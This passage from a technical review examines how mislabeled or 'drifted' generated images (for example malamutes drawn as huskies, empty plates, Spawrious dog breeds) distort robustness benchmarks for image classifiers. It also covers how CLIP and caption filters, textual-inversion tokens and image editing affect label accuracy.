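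Collecting more votes from non-specialists has not solved the problem. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) had five crowd workers judge the proposed labels for each of 24,889 photographs. For animals, they also counted the original label as a sixth vote, because they thought it might contain some expert knowledge from the photographs' source websites. The original label therefore counted as evidence of its own correctness. They concluded that their new labels were much better overall but only about as good as the original ones for fine-grained classes.

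Two audits from 2026 show that errors remain common in newer test sets. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that classifiers often get wrong. It matched 5,464 of these images to photographs relabeled by Volkov and colleagues, and 32% of the matched images had no correct label. That rate is far higher than for ImageNet as a whole, because selecting images that classifiers get wrong also selects images with wrong labels.

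Volkov and colleagues checked several other test sets using pictures on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer. In CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs for testing whether models rely on misleading cues, the shared answer differed from the label for 4.8% of these pictures. For the same classes in ImageNet, it differed from the corrected label for only 2.0%. The researchers estimate that at least 293 of CounterAnimal's 13,334 labels are wrong, assuming the two models are equally reliable on both sets. Labels on real photographs of animals in unusual places therefore need checking too.

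### How well people tell similar classes apart

Untrained people are poor at telling apart similar breeds and species. Beyer and colleagues showed crowd workers mistakes, some of which were "undecidable" to the workers because they couldn't distinguish the classes. Volkov and colleagues cite earlier work in which one expert's label was better than the average of ten crowd workers' labels.

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) asked annotators to rate both ImageNet labels and classifiers' predictions. For the best classifiers, the annotators rated the two almost equally on average, although many of the predictions differed from the labels. Some of those predictions were probably correct. But the study also mentions that such ratings can reward near misses, such as a similar dog breed. Someone who accepts a near miss will not notice that a malamute has become a husky.

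Training helps people tell the classes apart. Russakovsky and colleagues tested two people who had practised on ImageNet photographs, allowing them five guesses per picture. The one who had practised on 500 photographs got 5.1% of the test pictures wrong, and the one who had practised on 100 got 12.0% wrong. They took about a minute per picture on average, but identifying a breed of dog or a species of bird or monkey could take several minutes.

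Even the best-trained people do worse on organisms than on objects. On 1,000 photographs, the best human labeller in the comparison by Vasudevan and colleagues scored 95.4% on organisms and 99.0% on objects. The Greedy Soups classifier scored 98.4% on organisms and 98.8% on objects. The human's score on organisms would probably have been lower if the scoring had not merged the four weasel-family classes into one. The classifier had the advantage of having learned from ImageNet's own training labels, including their peculiarities.

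European polecats and domestic ferrets can interbreed, and Kisel and colleagues note that even experts may struggle to tell them apart. In their 2026 study, they add that people often recognise polecats by their surroundings instead of their features. This is a serious problem when the tester has changed the surroundings, because a person who sees a generated polecat on a sofa may call it a ferret even if the generator has drawn the polecat perfectly.

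People who check photographs can also use information from outside the picture. Volkov and colleagues show a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" that is actually a sidewinder, a North American species that non-experts can barely tell from the viper. They confirmed this with a reverse image search, which led to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Vasudevan and colleagues identified a yellow car as a taxi by working out the city from a bridge in the background and comparing the car with pictures of taxis there. Neither method works for a generated picture, which has no photographer and no real location. If the visible features in a generated picture fit both snake species, there may be no correct answer, and the tester should leave the picture out.

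### How well models tell them apart

CLIP's ability to recognise a breed depends heavily on the wording of the caption. When Kisel and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, an open version of the model, with the WordNet class names "redbone" and "bluetick", it recognised none of the dogs in either class. With "Redbone Coonhound" and "Bluetick Coonhound", it recognised 78% of each. An out-of-class filter that uses the short names could reject good pictures of these dogs.

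Better names can't fix a class whose photographs show a mix of categories. When Kisel and colleagues gave OpenCLIP the training photographs labelled "tiger cat", it classified 57.2% as tabby cats, 23.8% as tigers and only 6.9% as tiger cats. The photographs classified as tigers mostly showed real tigers and had the wrong label, while the terms "tabby" and "tiger cat" overlap in meaning. Keeping only the photographs classified as "tiger cat" would have removed 93% of the class.

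The closest test of how well multimodal models, which can answer questions about images, distinguish similar species again uses the weasel family. In 2026, Kisel and colleagues tested several models on 159 expert-labelled photographs. The models chose from the full list of 1,000 classes, with "black-footed ferret" renamed "domestic ferret". The table shows the percentage of photographs of each animal that four of the models recognised. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL are multimodal models, SigLIP 2 is a relative of CLIP, and EVA-02 is a classifier trained on ImageNet.

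| Model | Weasel | Mink | Polecat | Domestic ferret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 95 | 18 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL | 77 | 80 | 4 | 43 |
| SigLIP 2 giant | 100 | 98 | 79 | 91 |
| EVA-02 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 60 |

Judging from the percentages, only 28 of the photographs show polecats, of which GPT-4o recognised five and Qwen3-VL one. SigLIP 2 recognised 22, and although the sample is small, that gap is too large to be chance. GPT-4o would have been almost useless for checking whether a generated polecat had turned into a ferret, even though it recognised every weasel and every ferret.

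Newer models may do better on this test, but across all of ImageNet, GPT-5.4 matched the corrected labels of Volkov and colleagues on only 77.6% of photographs, compared with 89.0% for SigLIP2-g and 91.4% for EVA-02. GPT-5.4's lower score may be partly due to the method, in which the model names the object freely and a text encoder then picks the closest class name. None of these studies reports accuracy for dog breeds separately.

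Models are more useful for finding suspicious labels than for deciding which label is correct. In 2026, Kisel and colleagues asked annotators to recheck photographs where the team's new labels contradicted the original ones. Where GPT-4o also disagreed with the new label, the annotators adopted its answer or added it to their own about half the time. The automatic judge in *Hard or Mislabeled?* was right 86% of the time when it reported a label error, but it found only 68% of the errors.

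### Why checking for "a dog" is not enough

Suppose a tester generates 1,000 pictures from the prompt "a malamute in the snow", and 850 show malamutes, 100 show huskies and 50 show no dog. A filter that checks whether the picture contains a dog, like the keyword filter in *Spawrious*, removes the 50 pictures without a dog and keeps all 100 huskies. The share of wrong labels falls from 15% to 10.5%, but more checks of the same kind can't lower it further because both breeds pass.

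A useful check must identify the dog's breed from a list that includes the breeds it is likely to be confused with. If it identifies each breed correctly 90% of the time, it keeps 765 malamutes and 10 huskies, so only 1.3% of the remaining labels are wrong, but it also discards 85 good pictures.

The same check would give a poor estimate of how common drift is. It reports 90 of the real huskies and 85 of the malamutes as huskies, or 18.4% of the 950 dogs, when the true share is 10.5%. A tester who knows the check's error rates can correct for this:

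true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that is (0.184 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 10.5% again. The error rates should come from real photographs of dogs whose breed is known from a reliable source, such as a breeder, because ImageNet's labels may be wrong.

Those photographs also need to show the same scenes as the generated images. A model that has learned to associate huskies with snow might misclassify 30% of malamutes as huskies in snow but only 10% on grass. Without a separate correction for each scene, the measured drift would be much higher in snow even if the generator drew malamutes equally well in both scenes.

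Hiding the background reduces this problem for both people and models, but it can make identification harder. When Volkov and colleagues gave SigLIP2-g only a tight crop of the largest object in each photograph, its accuracy fell from 89.0% to 82.2%. Part of that drop probably comes from stricter scoring, because labels for other objects in the picture no longer counted as correct.

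## A plate in the grass: when the generator's idea of a class differs from ImageNet's

Almost anyone can recognise a plate, so a test on plates avoids the trouble people have identifying dog breeds, but it can still give a misleading result. Vendrow and colleagues generated pictures of plates in the grass, and a ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, failed on nearly all of them, though the grass had little to do with the failures.

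### Grass or missing food

They first prompted Stable Diffusion with "a photo of a plate in the grass". The classifier recognised the plate in only 2% of the pictures. Taken at face value, this would mean that a grass background almost always prevents the classifier from recognising a plate.

They then generated plates with a second method, which learns what the class looks like from ImageNet's own photographs. The classifier got 90% of these pictures right when the prompt mentioned no scene and 75% when it mentioned grass. The 15-point drop is a real weakness, but a far smaller one than the first test suggested.

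The second method usually put food on the plates, as in ImageNet, whereas Stable Diffusion's plates were almost all empty, even when the prompt mentioned no scene. When the researchers used the second method to generate empty plates, accuracy fell from 90% to 6%.

Finally, they photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and ran the same classifier on the photographs. They present the results as confirmation that the missing food caused the failure. This check is useful because it involves no generator, but it is small. The paper shows individual photographs with the classifier's predictions and reports no accuracy figure.

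Removing the food lowered accuracy by 84 points, and adding grass lowered it by 15. These figures don't account for the 2% exactly, because the paper gives no accuracy for empty plates in grass made with the second method, and Stable Diffusion's plates may differ from ImageNet's in style or camera angle. Still, an accuracy of 6% leaves little for other causes to explain. Plates with blueberries also lowered accuracy a great deal, so food alone isn't enough for the classifier. It may depend on the kinds of meals that ImageNet's plates usually hold.

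### A correct label and a wrong explanation

An empty plate is still a plate in ordinary usage, so this is a composition shift and the prompt label remains true. But ImageNet's class comes from the WordNet sense of "plate" that means a main course served on a plate, which strictly excludes an empty plate. Vendrow and colleagues use the everyday meaning, as most testers probably would.

The classifier's errors on empty plates are therefore real, unlike when it is marked wrong for correctly identifying a husky in an image labeled "malamute". But in both cases, low accuracy on pictures with a new background misleads the tester by making the background look like the cause. Someone who trusted the 2% might collect more training photographs of plates in grass, when photographs of empty plates would help far more.

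A comparison set from the same generator, without the grass, would have exposed the problem, which is that the classifier did badly on Stable Diffusion's plates whatever scene the prompt described. But subtracting one score from the other would not have recovered the effect of the grass. If the plain plates had scored 6%, the accuracy drop would have been only 4 points, because accuracy that starts at 6% can't fall by more than 6 points.

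### Learning a token from photographs

The second method uses textual inversion, which *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced to teach a generator about a particular object, such as someone's own teapot. A text encoder first looks up each word of a prompt in a dictionary that gives it a starting list of numbers, then relates the words to each other. Textual inversion adds a made-up word, S*, to this dictionary and searches for the numbers that best represent the object.

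Each training step takes a photograph of the object, adds random noise to it, and gives the result to the generator with a neutral prompt such as "A photo of S*". The generator estimates the noise. The error in its estimate shows how to adjust the numbers for S*, and nothing else changes, because the text encoder and the network that draws the picture are both frozen. The search can be written as

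v* = the v that minimises the average of ‖ε − ε̂(noisy picture, t, prompt)‖²

where v is the list of numbers for S*, ε is the noise added, ε̂ is the generator's estimate of it, and t is the noise level. The prompt affects the estimate, and v affects the prompt.

Since the generator hasn't changed, it responds to words such as "grass" and "beach" as before. S* goes into a prompt like any other word, as in "A photo of S* in the grass".

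Gal and colleagues typically used three to five photographs per object and 5,000 steps, which took about two hours. Vendrow and colleagues applied the method to whole classes. They learned one token for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from that class's training photographs, with 3,000 steps per token, and called the result ImageNet*. They also released the tokens and a set of test pictures, with 50 per class for each of 23 shifts.

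The method worked here because a token learned from photographs of full plates will mostly produce images of full plates. It should also reproduce ImageNet's mistakes, so a token for "black-footed ferret" would probably produce images of domestic ferrets. Those images would be mislabeled, but that may be acceptable to a tester who wants to know how a classifier trained on the same photographs performs when the background is a beach.

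Plates are an extreme case. *CNS-Bench* compared learned tokens with class names on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, without changing the scene. A ResNet-50 recognised 68% of the pictures made from names and 74% of those made from tokens. The pictures made from tokens were also closer to ImageNet's overall, with an FID (a measure of how far apart two sets of pictures are) of 27.1, compared with 33.8 for names. The average gain of 6 points is modest, but it can hide a few classes like "plate", where the generator and ImageNet differ completely.

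### Breeds that the generator can't link to a name

Learned tokens could be especially useful for rare breeds. Vendrow and colleagues say that their method can generate a particular breed of dog even if the generator doesn't associate that breed with any description in words. This is right in principle, because the token is learned from photographs. It is less clear how well one token can separate two similar breeds. Gal and colleagues warn that textual inversion may capture the "semantic" essence of an object without its precise shape, and breeds often differ in precise shape.

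Vendrow and colleagues give qualitative evidence on this point. They learned tokens for the classes of two fine-grained datasets, Oxford-IIIT Pet (cat and dog breeds) and FGVC-Aircraft. They started each token from the embedding of "pet" or "airplane", because the generator might associate a label such as the aircraft type "E-170" with something else. The breed or aircraft type therefore had to come from the photographs. The paper shows unfiltered sample pictures, such as sleeping pets and aircraft flying through clouds, but doesn't report how many show the right breed or type.

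In *Discriminative Class Tokens for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Schwartz, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2023) use a related method. They add a learned token in front of the class name and adjust it until a classifier recognises the generated pictures. For "Appenzeller", a dog breed, Stable Diffusion drew a group of people from the Appenzell area, but adding the token produced a dog. On bird species, a classifier recognised 39.7% of the pictures made from names alone and 57.9% of those made with tokens.

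That gain is partly circular because the researchers had trained the tokens with the same classifier. When they used a different classifier on 179 of the species, its accuracy rose only from 28.5% to 32.8%. The tokens probably added some correct detail, since they also raised the accuracy of classifiers trained only on generated birds from 37.1% to 48.6% on real photographs. But even the classifier used to train the tokens failed to recognise more than 40% of the pictures.

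Yang and colleagues provide an indirect comparison on the same pet and aircraft datasets. Among the methods they tested, Da-fusion uses textual inversion and RealGuidance uses plain class descriptions. The table shows the accuracy of three kinds of classifier trained on five real photographs per class, with and without added generated pictures.

| Classifier's earlier training | Dataset | Real photographs only | With RealGuidance (names) | With Da-fusion (tokens) |
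|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Aircraft | 39.6 | 35.5 | 42.6 |
| MAE | Aircraft | 41.1 | 38.7 | 47.0 |
| CLIP | Aircraft | 44.4 | 43.1 | 42.4 |
| ImageNet | Pets | 83.2 | 87.3 | 86.2 |
| MAE | Pets | 76.8 | 80.6 | 75.5 |
| CLIP | Pets | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.6 |

On aircraft, which Stable Diffusion represents poorly, tokens did better than names for two of the three classifiers. On pets, names did slightly better in every comparison. This fits the idea that a token helps most when the generator has barely learned the name, but the two methods differ in other ways, and nobody checked the breeds in the pictures. A token for a well-known breed such as the Siberian husky may add little.

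### Whether a husky token brings its own snow

Textual inversion has no mechanism for separating a dog from its surroundings. If the prompt is "A photo of S*" and the photograph shows a husky in snow, the generator can estimate the noise better when S* stands for both the husky and the snow, so a token learned from such photographs might add snow to every picture.

Several studies have found leaks of this kind. Kim, Park and Rhee (2024) show in *Selectively Informative Description can Reduce Undesired Embedding Entanglements in Text-to-Image Personalization* that learned words can absorb the background, nearby objects and even the subject's pose. Their examples include textual inversion and three methods that also change parts of the generator. They note that this happens much less often when the photographs show varied views and few other objects. An ImageNet class has hundreds of photographs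 by different people, so the token shouldn't absorb one owner's garden, but it could absorb snow if snow appears in a large share of the photographs.

Schwartz and colleagues' token for the ImageNet class "American lobster" led the generator to draw the lobster on a plate. The researchers checked 100 ImageNet training photographs of that class, and 55 showed a lobster served as food on a plate. They caution that the effect may come from where the search for the token happened to stop. *DDB*, a 2025 study of misleading cues in training data, describes a token learned from pictures of non-blond women. The study's researchers wanted to repaint only the hair, but when the repainted area also included the face, the token produced a woman's face.

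None of these studies counted how often a husky token produces snow. A simple way to do so would be to generate one set of huskies with the token and another with the name, with no scene in either prompt, and compare how often snow appears in each set and in ImageNet's photographs.

The plate experiment offers some reassurance. Food often appears with plates, roughly as snow does with huskies, and the plate token clearly carried food with it. But asking for an empty plate changed the pictures enough to lower accuracy to 6%. Words in the prompt can therefore override what a token carries, and "on the beach" may similarly replace a husky's snow.

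If some snow remains, it affects the comparison more than it affects the label. Husky pictures generated without a scene in the prompt would already contain snow, so adding "in the snow" would change little and the accuracy drop would be small. The same words would change much more for a breed that people usually photograph on grass. A tester could then mistake a difference in the original backgrounds for a difference in how well the classifier handles the two breeds.

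Tokens also don't rule out label drift. They avoid relying on captions that name the wrong breed, but the scene can still affect how the generator draws the dog. No study here compares how often one breed changes into a similar one with tokens and with breed names.

Some training methods reduce the leak. Kim, Park and Rhee describe the background in the training captions, so that the new word doesn't have to encode it. *Towards More Accurate Personalized Image Generation* (2025) trains a second token to capture the background. Gal and colleagues had earlier given each photograph its own token for such details, but found that their extensions didn't improve on a single token.

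The aircraft test by Yang and colleagues suggests that better captions may not be enough. Their classifier reached 68.0% with neither detailed captions nor shuffled backgrounds. Adding only the captions lowered this to 65.9%, while adding only the shuffling raised it to 70.1%. The captions helped only when combined with shuffling, and that combination gave the best result.

### What the CLIP filter keeps

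Generators sometimes leave out the object or the scene, so Vendrow and colleagues filtered the ImageNet* pictures with CLIP. To check for the object, they kept a picture only if its match with the class caption scored at or above the 20th percentile for that class's validation photographs.

To check the scene, they used captions such as "a photo in the snow" and set a threshold for each shift by eye. They looked at a few pictures at each of several score levels and chose the lowest level at which all of those pictures showed the scene. A picture with a scene has to pass both checks. The table gives the percentage of pictures that remained for each of the 23 shifts. Without a shift, 92.6% remained.

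| Kind of change | Pictures kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Place or ground | Grass 80.3, rocks 76.6, snow 73.2, forest 67.3, road 64.5, beach 62.9, water 60.1 |
| Weather or light | Bright sunlight 89.9, studio lighting 66.6, dusk 61.9, night 61.1, fog 59.3, rain 48.3 |
| Colour of the object | Red 59.6, blue 59.1, green 51.3, yellow 43.3, orange 41.0 |
| Something added | A flower 61.9, a person 29.9 |
| Style | Oil painting 67.2, pencil sketch 61.8, embroidery 33.0 |

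The filter removes a snow picture if the object has lost its class or if the snow is missing or too faint, so the 26.8% it removed may include perfect malamutes. The percentages don't separate the two reasons, so they can't be used to rank the scenes by how much they change the object. Rain, for example, may have a low yield because it is hard to draw, or because the researchers happened to choose a strict threshold for it.

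The object check is a poor measure of drift even by itself. It would reject about 20% of real validation photographs, yet it rejected only 7.4% of the generated pictures without a shift. The generated pictures are unlikely to have more accurate labels than the photographs. They probably show the object more clearly, and Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder, which may help them match the captions. A dog that is small or half hidden by snow can score badly even when its breed is right. When *CNS-Bench* compared a CLIP filter with human labels, the filter removed 36% of the good pictures.

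The filter can also keep pictures of the wrong breed, because it doesn't check whether another class name would fit better. A husky may match "a photo of a malamute" well enough to pass. Suppose a tester generates 1,000 pictures of malamutes in snow and 732 pass. All 732 might show malamutes, or 632 might show malamutes and 100 huskies. The yield is 73.2% either way, but in the second case almost 14% of the pictures that passed are mislabeled.

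Filtering also changes which classes are evaluated. For each shift, Vendrow and colleagues included only classes with at least five pictures left after filtering, and compared accuracy on those pictures with accuracy on unshifted pictures of the same classes. The rain results may therefore leave out a class that the generator can't place in the rain but keep one whose pictures now show a closely related class.

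Any remaining drift would affect both measures the study reports for each shift: the average accuracy drop across many classifiers, and how much accuracy under the shift rises when a classifier is better on unshifted pictures. Wrong labels would make the drop larger. They would also make the rise smaller, because a better classifier gains nothing from recognising a husky labelled "malamute". The study found that better classifiers improved less under changes of lighting than under changes of background. Drift is an unlikely explanation, since a change of lighting is less likely to make the generator draw a different animal.

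### Asking crowd workers

Vendrow and colleagues also had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk check the pictures. The workers saw grids of 48 pictures with a single label, such as "golden retriever" or "on the beach", and selected every picture that fitted it. Five workers labelled each grid. The researchers used the share who selected a picture, called its selection frequency, to estimate how likely the label was to be true of that picture.

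The study compared ImageNet* with pictures from the Bing search engine and from LAION-5B, a large web collection, and included ImageNet photographs as a control. It covered pictures with no shift and pictures with one of five shifts: night, blue, beach, snow or sketch. Workers found both the object and the requested shift more often in ImageNet* pictures than in Bing's. LAION pictures showed the shift about as often as ImageNet* pictures did, but the object less often. Workers found both more often in ImageNet* pictures after filtering with CLIP.

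This is good evidence that the method usually produces recognisable objects in the requested scenes and that the filter removes some failures, but it is much weaker evidence about breeds. Workers judged one name at a time, and if all five selected a husky in a grid labelled "malamute", it would get a selection frequency of 100%, the same as a real malamute. The published results also combine all the classes, so a high rate for plates and bridges could hide a low one for dogs.

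## Four dog breeds in six places: a filter that checks only for a dog

*Spawrious* is a benchmark of 152,064 dog pictures, all generated with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They show bulldogs, dachshunds, labradors and corgis in six places: desert, jungle, dirt, snow, beach and mountains. Researchers use the benchmark to measure how much classifiers rely on backgrounds, which only works if the breed stays the same when the place changes.

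The prompts also varied the coat colour (black, brown, white or unspecified), the pose, and the time of day or weather. A prompt for an unusual combination, such as a white dachshund, might produce another breed. The benchmark's makers chose the colours at random, so such errors should be about equally common in every place.

### How the benchmark pairs breeds with places

In the one-to-one design, each breed has its own place during training. In the Easy version, the training images show bulldogs in the desert, dachshunds in the jungle, labradors on dirt and corgis in the snow. At test time, bulldogs and labradors swap places, and so do dachshunds and corgis. A classifier that has learned to associate snow with corgis will probably misclassify a dachshund in the snow as a corgi.

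The training pictures come in two sets. Each breed appears in its own place in 97% of its pictures in one set and 87% in the other. The rest show a beach, which all four breeds share. Some training methods compare the two sets and can use the difference between 97% and 87% as a clue that the place doesn't determine the breed.

In the many-to-many design, two breeds share two places, with no exceptions. The paper's Hard version trains on bulldogs and dachshunds on the beach and in snow, and on labradors and corgis in the mountains and the desert. The two pairs of breeds swap places at test time, so the background narrows the answer to two breeds during training but points to the wrong two in the test.

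When the test pictures kept the training pairing, every method scored 98–99%. After the exchange, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored between 53% and 84%, depending on the version. The researchers also tried five training methods designed to cope with such changes. The best result on each version ranged from 68% to 90%.

The names Easy, Medium and Hard reflect how well an ordinarily trained classifier did, and the researchers found four of the six versions by a random search over pairings. This procedure could favour label drift. If the generator often changes the breed when it puts a particular breed in a particular place, the classifier's accuracy on those images will be low, and a version that tests on them will look hard.

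### What the caption filter lets through

Stable Diffusion sometimes ignored part of the prompt and left out the dog. To remove those pictures, the benchmark's makers captioned every image with a model called ViT-GPT2 and kept only those whose captions contained "important keywords". The paper gives "dog" as an example but doesn't print the full list. The list probably contains no breeds, because general captioning models tend to write something like "a dog standing in the snow", and requiring the word "labrador" would have removed most of the good labrador images too. If "dog" is enough, an image whose labrador has turned into a husky or a golden retriever passes and keeps the label "labrador".

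The paper reports no check of the breed by people or by a model, and its limitations section doesn't mention wrong labels. Later users have checked again for dogs, but not for breeds. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) ran SAM3, a model that outlines whatever object a text names, with the prompt "dog". It failed to find a dog in fewer than 0.1% of the pictures, mostly ones where the dog was tiny and far away, so the caption filter worked as intended.

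Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, also used the prompt "dog" to locate the dogs they moved into new scenes. They inspected a sample of 100 edited pictures for damage, which involves comparing each dog with its original rather than with its label. They treat the label as "fixed by the benchmark construction".

### Changing into one of the four breeds, or into a fifth

Drift among these four breeds is likely to be small. A bulldog has a flat face, a dachshund has a long body on very short legs, a corgi has upright ears, and a labrador has none of these features. Turning one into another takes a much larger change than turning a malamute into a husky. All four are also popular breeds, so the generator has probably learned their names well.

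But the wrong dog could belong to a breed outside the four. A labrador with a longer coat looks like a golden retriever, and a bulldog with longer legs might look like a boxer. Each of these small changes makes the label false. Switching between Pembroke and Cardigan corgis is harmless here, because the label is just "corgi", but it would be label drift in ImageNet, which has a class for each.

The classifier can choose only among the four breeds, so drift to a fifth breed has an unpredictable effect on its score. If an image labeled "labrador" drifts to a golden retriever, the classifier will probably still answer "labrador" and get a point. A husky has no close match among the four, and its upright ears may lead the classifier to answer "corgi".

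### Drift that looks like reliance on the background

Suppose prompts for a dachshund in the snow sometimes produce a husky. A classifier that ignores the background might mistake the husky for a corgi because of its ears. In the Easy one-to-one version, the training pictures with snow showed corgis, so the snow would appear to have caused this mistake.

Errors on the benchmark followed the background. In the Hard one-to-one version, the training dogs in snow were labradors and the test dogs in snow were dachshunds. The most common error was calling a dachshund a labrador. This suggests that the classifier relied on the snow, since there is no obvious reason for a generator to draw snowy dachshunds as labradors.

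Comparing the benchmark's Easy and Hard one-to-one versions allows a stricter test. Both have test images of dachshunds in snow, but the training dogs in snow are corgis in Easy and labradors in Hard. If the snow causes the errors, the wrong answer should change from "corgi" in Easy to "labrador" in Hard. If the generator drew the wrong breed, the wrong answer should mostly stay the same.

Cropping experiments provide more evidence that classifiers do rely on the background. *A²* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) used a small model's attention to find the main object in each picture, then classified only crops from that area. On the many-to-many Hard test, a classifier built on a small vision model scored 66.6% on whole pictures and 82.4% on crops. Cropping doesn't change the dog's breed, so label drift is a poor explanation for the 15.8-point gain. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*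 (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) likewise found that classifying only the cropped dog beat earlier methods that change the training to reduce the background's influence.

### Results from 2026

Researchers still use the benchmark as a hard test. In *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) trained one classifier to recognise the breed and another to recognise the place, and penalised the first for using the same parts of the picture as the second. On the many-to-many Hard version, this raised accuracy from 77.4% with ordinary training to 82.2%. In the worst group, the combination of breed and place with the lowest accuracy, it rose from 54.9% to 66.3%. The size of this gain is uncertain because the result varied by several points among the three training runs.

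The table shows results, in percent, from Roder and Schweighofer next to the original ones for ordinary training. All the trained classifiers are ResNet-50s. AutoBackSwap, the method Roder and Schweighofer introduce, trains on dogs pasted onto other backgrounds. CLIP is not trained on the benchmark and chooses among the four breed names.

| Version | Ordinary training, 2023 | Ordinary training, 2026 | AutoBackSwap | CLIP | CLIP, worst group |
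|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one Easy | 77.5 | 93.3 | 95.8 | 93.4 | 79.6 |
| One-to-one Medium | 76.6 | 80.8 | 91.5 | 95.5 | 90.3 |
| One-to-one Hard | 71.3 | 87.9 | 92.7 | 91.9 | 79.6 |
| Many-to-many Easy | 83.8 | 93.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 92.4 |
| Many-to-many Medium | 53.1 | 80.4 | 91.2 | 94.0 | 87.2 |
| Many-to-many Hard | 58.7 | 74.9 | 85.7 | 92.8 | 79.9 |

The many-to-many rows may not compare the same pictures across years. Roder and Schweighofer noticed that the original paper and its official code differ on which pairings are Easy, Medium and Hard, and they followed the code. The original paper also contradicts itself. Its list of pairings for the Hard version pairs bulldogs with snow in the training images, but one of its examples of errors pairs labradors with snow there.

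The one-to-one versions don't have this problem. On Easy, accuracy with ordinary training went from 77.5% to 93.3% with the same type of network, and Medina and colleagues got 91.0%. The difference probably comes from the training settings, because the test pictures are the same. Wrong labels are therefore unlikely to explain most of the errors from 2023.

### How much drift the high scores allow

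A high score limits how many labels can be wrong, because a classifier that recognises the dog in a mislabeled picture loses a point. Let A be the accuracy, d the share of pictures with a wrong label, and m the share of those pictures for which the classifier gives the wrong label anyway. The mislabeled pictures that count as errors make up d × (1 − m) of the test, which can't be more than the total error, 1 − A. Therefore:

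d ≤ (1 − A) / (1 − m)

If a dog has changed into another of the four breeds, a good classifier will usually name the new breed, so m is close to zero. Across the studies from 2026, the best accuracy on each version was between 94% and 97%. Drift among the four breeds should therefore affect at most about 3% to 6% of the test pictures. The true share is probably lower, since even the best classifiers misidentify some dogs whose breed hasn't changed.

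The limit is much weaker when pictures drift to a fifth breed. Suppose some pictures labeled "labrador" show golden retrievers, and the classifier calls 90% of those labradors. Then m is 0.9, and an accuracy of 97% would allow up to 30% of the labels to be wrong. This kind of drift does little damage to a four-breed test, because most of the mislabeled pictures are still scored as correct. It would do much more damage if someone reused the pictures to test a classifier on all the ImageNet breeds, which include the golden retriever.

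None of these studies let a model name a fifth breed. Roder and Schweighofer also tested Qwen3-VL, but they told it to reply with one of the four names. Asking the same model to choose from a long list of breeds would be a simple way to look for this kind of drift.

The score also needs to come from a suitable classifier and test. The 98–99% that classifiers reached with the training pairing is almost no help, because they could often identify the breed from the background. Classifiers trained on the benchmark also learn whatever the generator draws for each name. If it drew golden retrievers for "labrador" in every place, they would learn to call those dogs labradors and could still score well on a test that swapped the breeds' backgrounds.

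CLIP avoids this problem because it learned the breeds elsewhere. But it isn't fully independent of the generator, because the version Roder and Schweighofer used was trained on LAION-2B, which is part of LAION-5B, the collection of web images that Stable Diffusion's training data came from. If many captions there gave the wrong breed, both models could have learned the same mistake. Such mistakes are probably uncommon for four such familiar breeds.

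An average can also hide a lot of drift in one combination of breed and place. CLIP scored 79.6% on its worst group in both the Easy and the Hard one-to-one versions, so its predictions did not match about one label in five in that group. The two versions differ only in their bulldogs, which are on dirt in Easy and in the mountains in Hard. The worst group is probably one they share: dachshunds in snow, labradors in the desert or corgis in the jungle.

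Most of those disagreements are probably CLIP's mistakes. Roder and Schweighofer also tested an older method that trains with outlines of the dogs, and it averaged 93.3% accuracy even on its worst group in the Easy version. So at most about 7% of the pictures in any group could have drifted to another of the four breeds, which is roughly a third of the disagreements in CLIP's worst group. This assumes that the trained classifier hasn't learned to accept the generator's mistakes.

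CLIP's average is 1.5 points lower in Hard than in Easy, and bulldogs are one of four groups of equal size. If the other three groups contain the same pictures in both tests, CLIP must do about 6 points worse on bulldogs in the mountains than on bulldogs on dirt. Someone would have to look at the pictures to tell whether the generator draws worse bulldogs in the mountains or CLIP recognises them less well there, perhaps because they are smaller in the picture.

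The many-to-many results help answer the concern that the search for hard versions selected for label drift. CLIP's accuracy falls from 97.0% on Easy to 92.8% on Hard. CLIP never saw the training pairings, so they can't have caused this drop, but label drift could have caused some of it. With ordinary training, accuracy falls by 18.1 points between the same two versions. Even if drift caused all of CLIP's 4.2-point drop, a similar amount of drift would explain less than a quarter of the 18.1-point drop.

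Roder and Schweighofer later made a similar benchmark with a newer generator, FLUX.1-schnell. It shows sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road scenes. They report no check of the vehicle type. Drift seems more likely here than with the dogs, since a minivan differs from an SUV in only a few ways and people rarely photograph minivans off-road. Ordinary training reached 37.9%, but the best classifier reached 96.3%. If that classifier recognises a changed vehicle as its new type, at most about 4% of the labels can be wrong because the generator drew another of the four types.

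## Starting from real photographs: sled dogs and animals kept pixel for pixel

A tester who edits a photograph, instead of generating a picture from a prompt, can compare the same animal before and after the change. If a classifier recognises a malamute on grass but misses it after the background is changed to snow, the edit must have caused the error, but it may also have changed the dog. Some methods redraw the whole picture, while others repaint only the area outside the animal's outline.

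### Changing one phrase and redrawing the picture

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) redraws the whole picture. A captioning model, BLIP-2, first describes the photograph in at least 20 words. LLaMA-7B, a language model the researchers trained on about 600 sample edits, then changes one part of the caption: the subject, another object, an adjective, the background, or the medium, such as turning a photo into a painting. Stable Diffusion redraws the photograph to match the new caption, and the new image keeps the original label.

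To keep the new picture close to the original, LANCE first works backwards to find noise from which Stable Diffusion can reproduce the photograph almost exactly. It then generates the new picture from the same noise, using the edited caption. It also copies attention maps from the original to help preserve the layout. It tries doing this for between 40% and 90% of the steps and uses CLIP to judge the results.

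Prabhu and colleagues note that large changes, such as a new background or new weather, need less copying from the original. So the edits most likely to cause label drift are also the ones in which the generator can alter the animal most.

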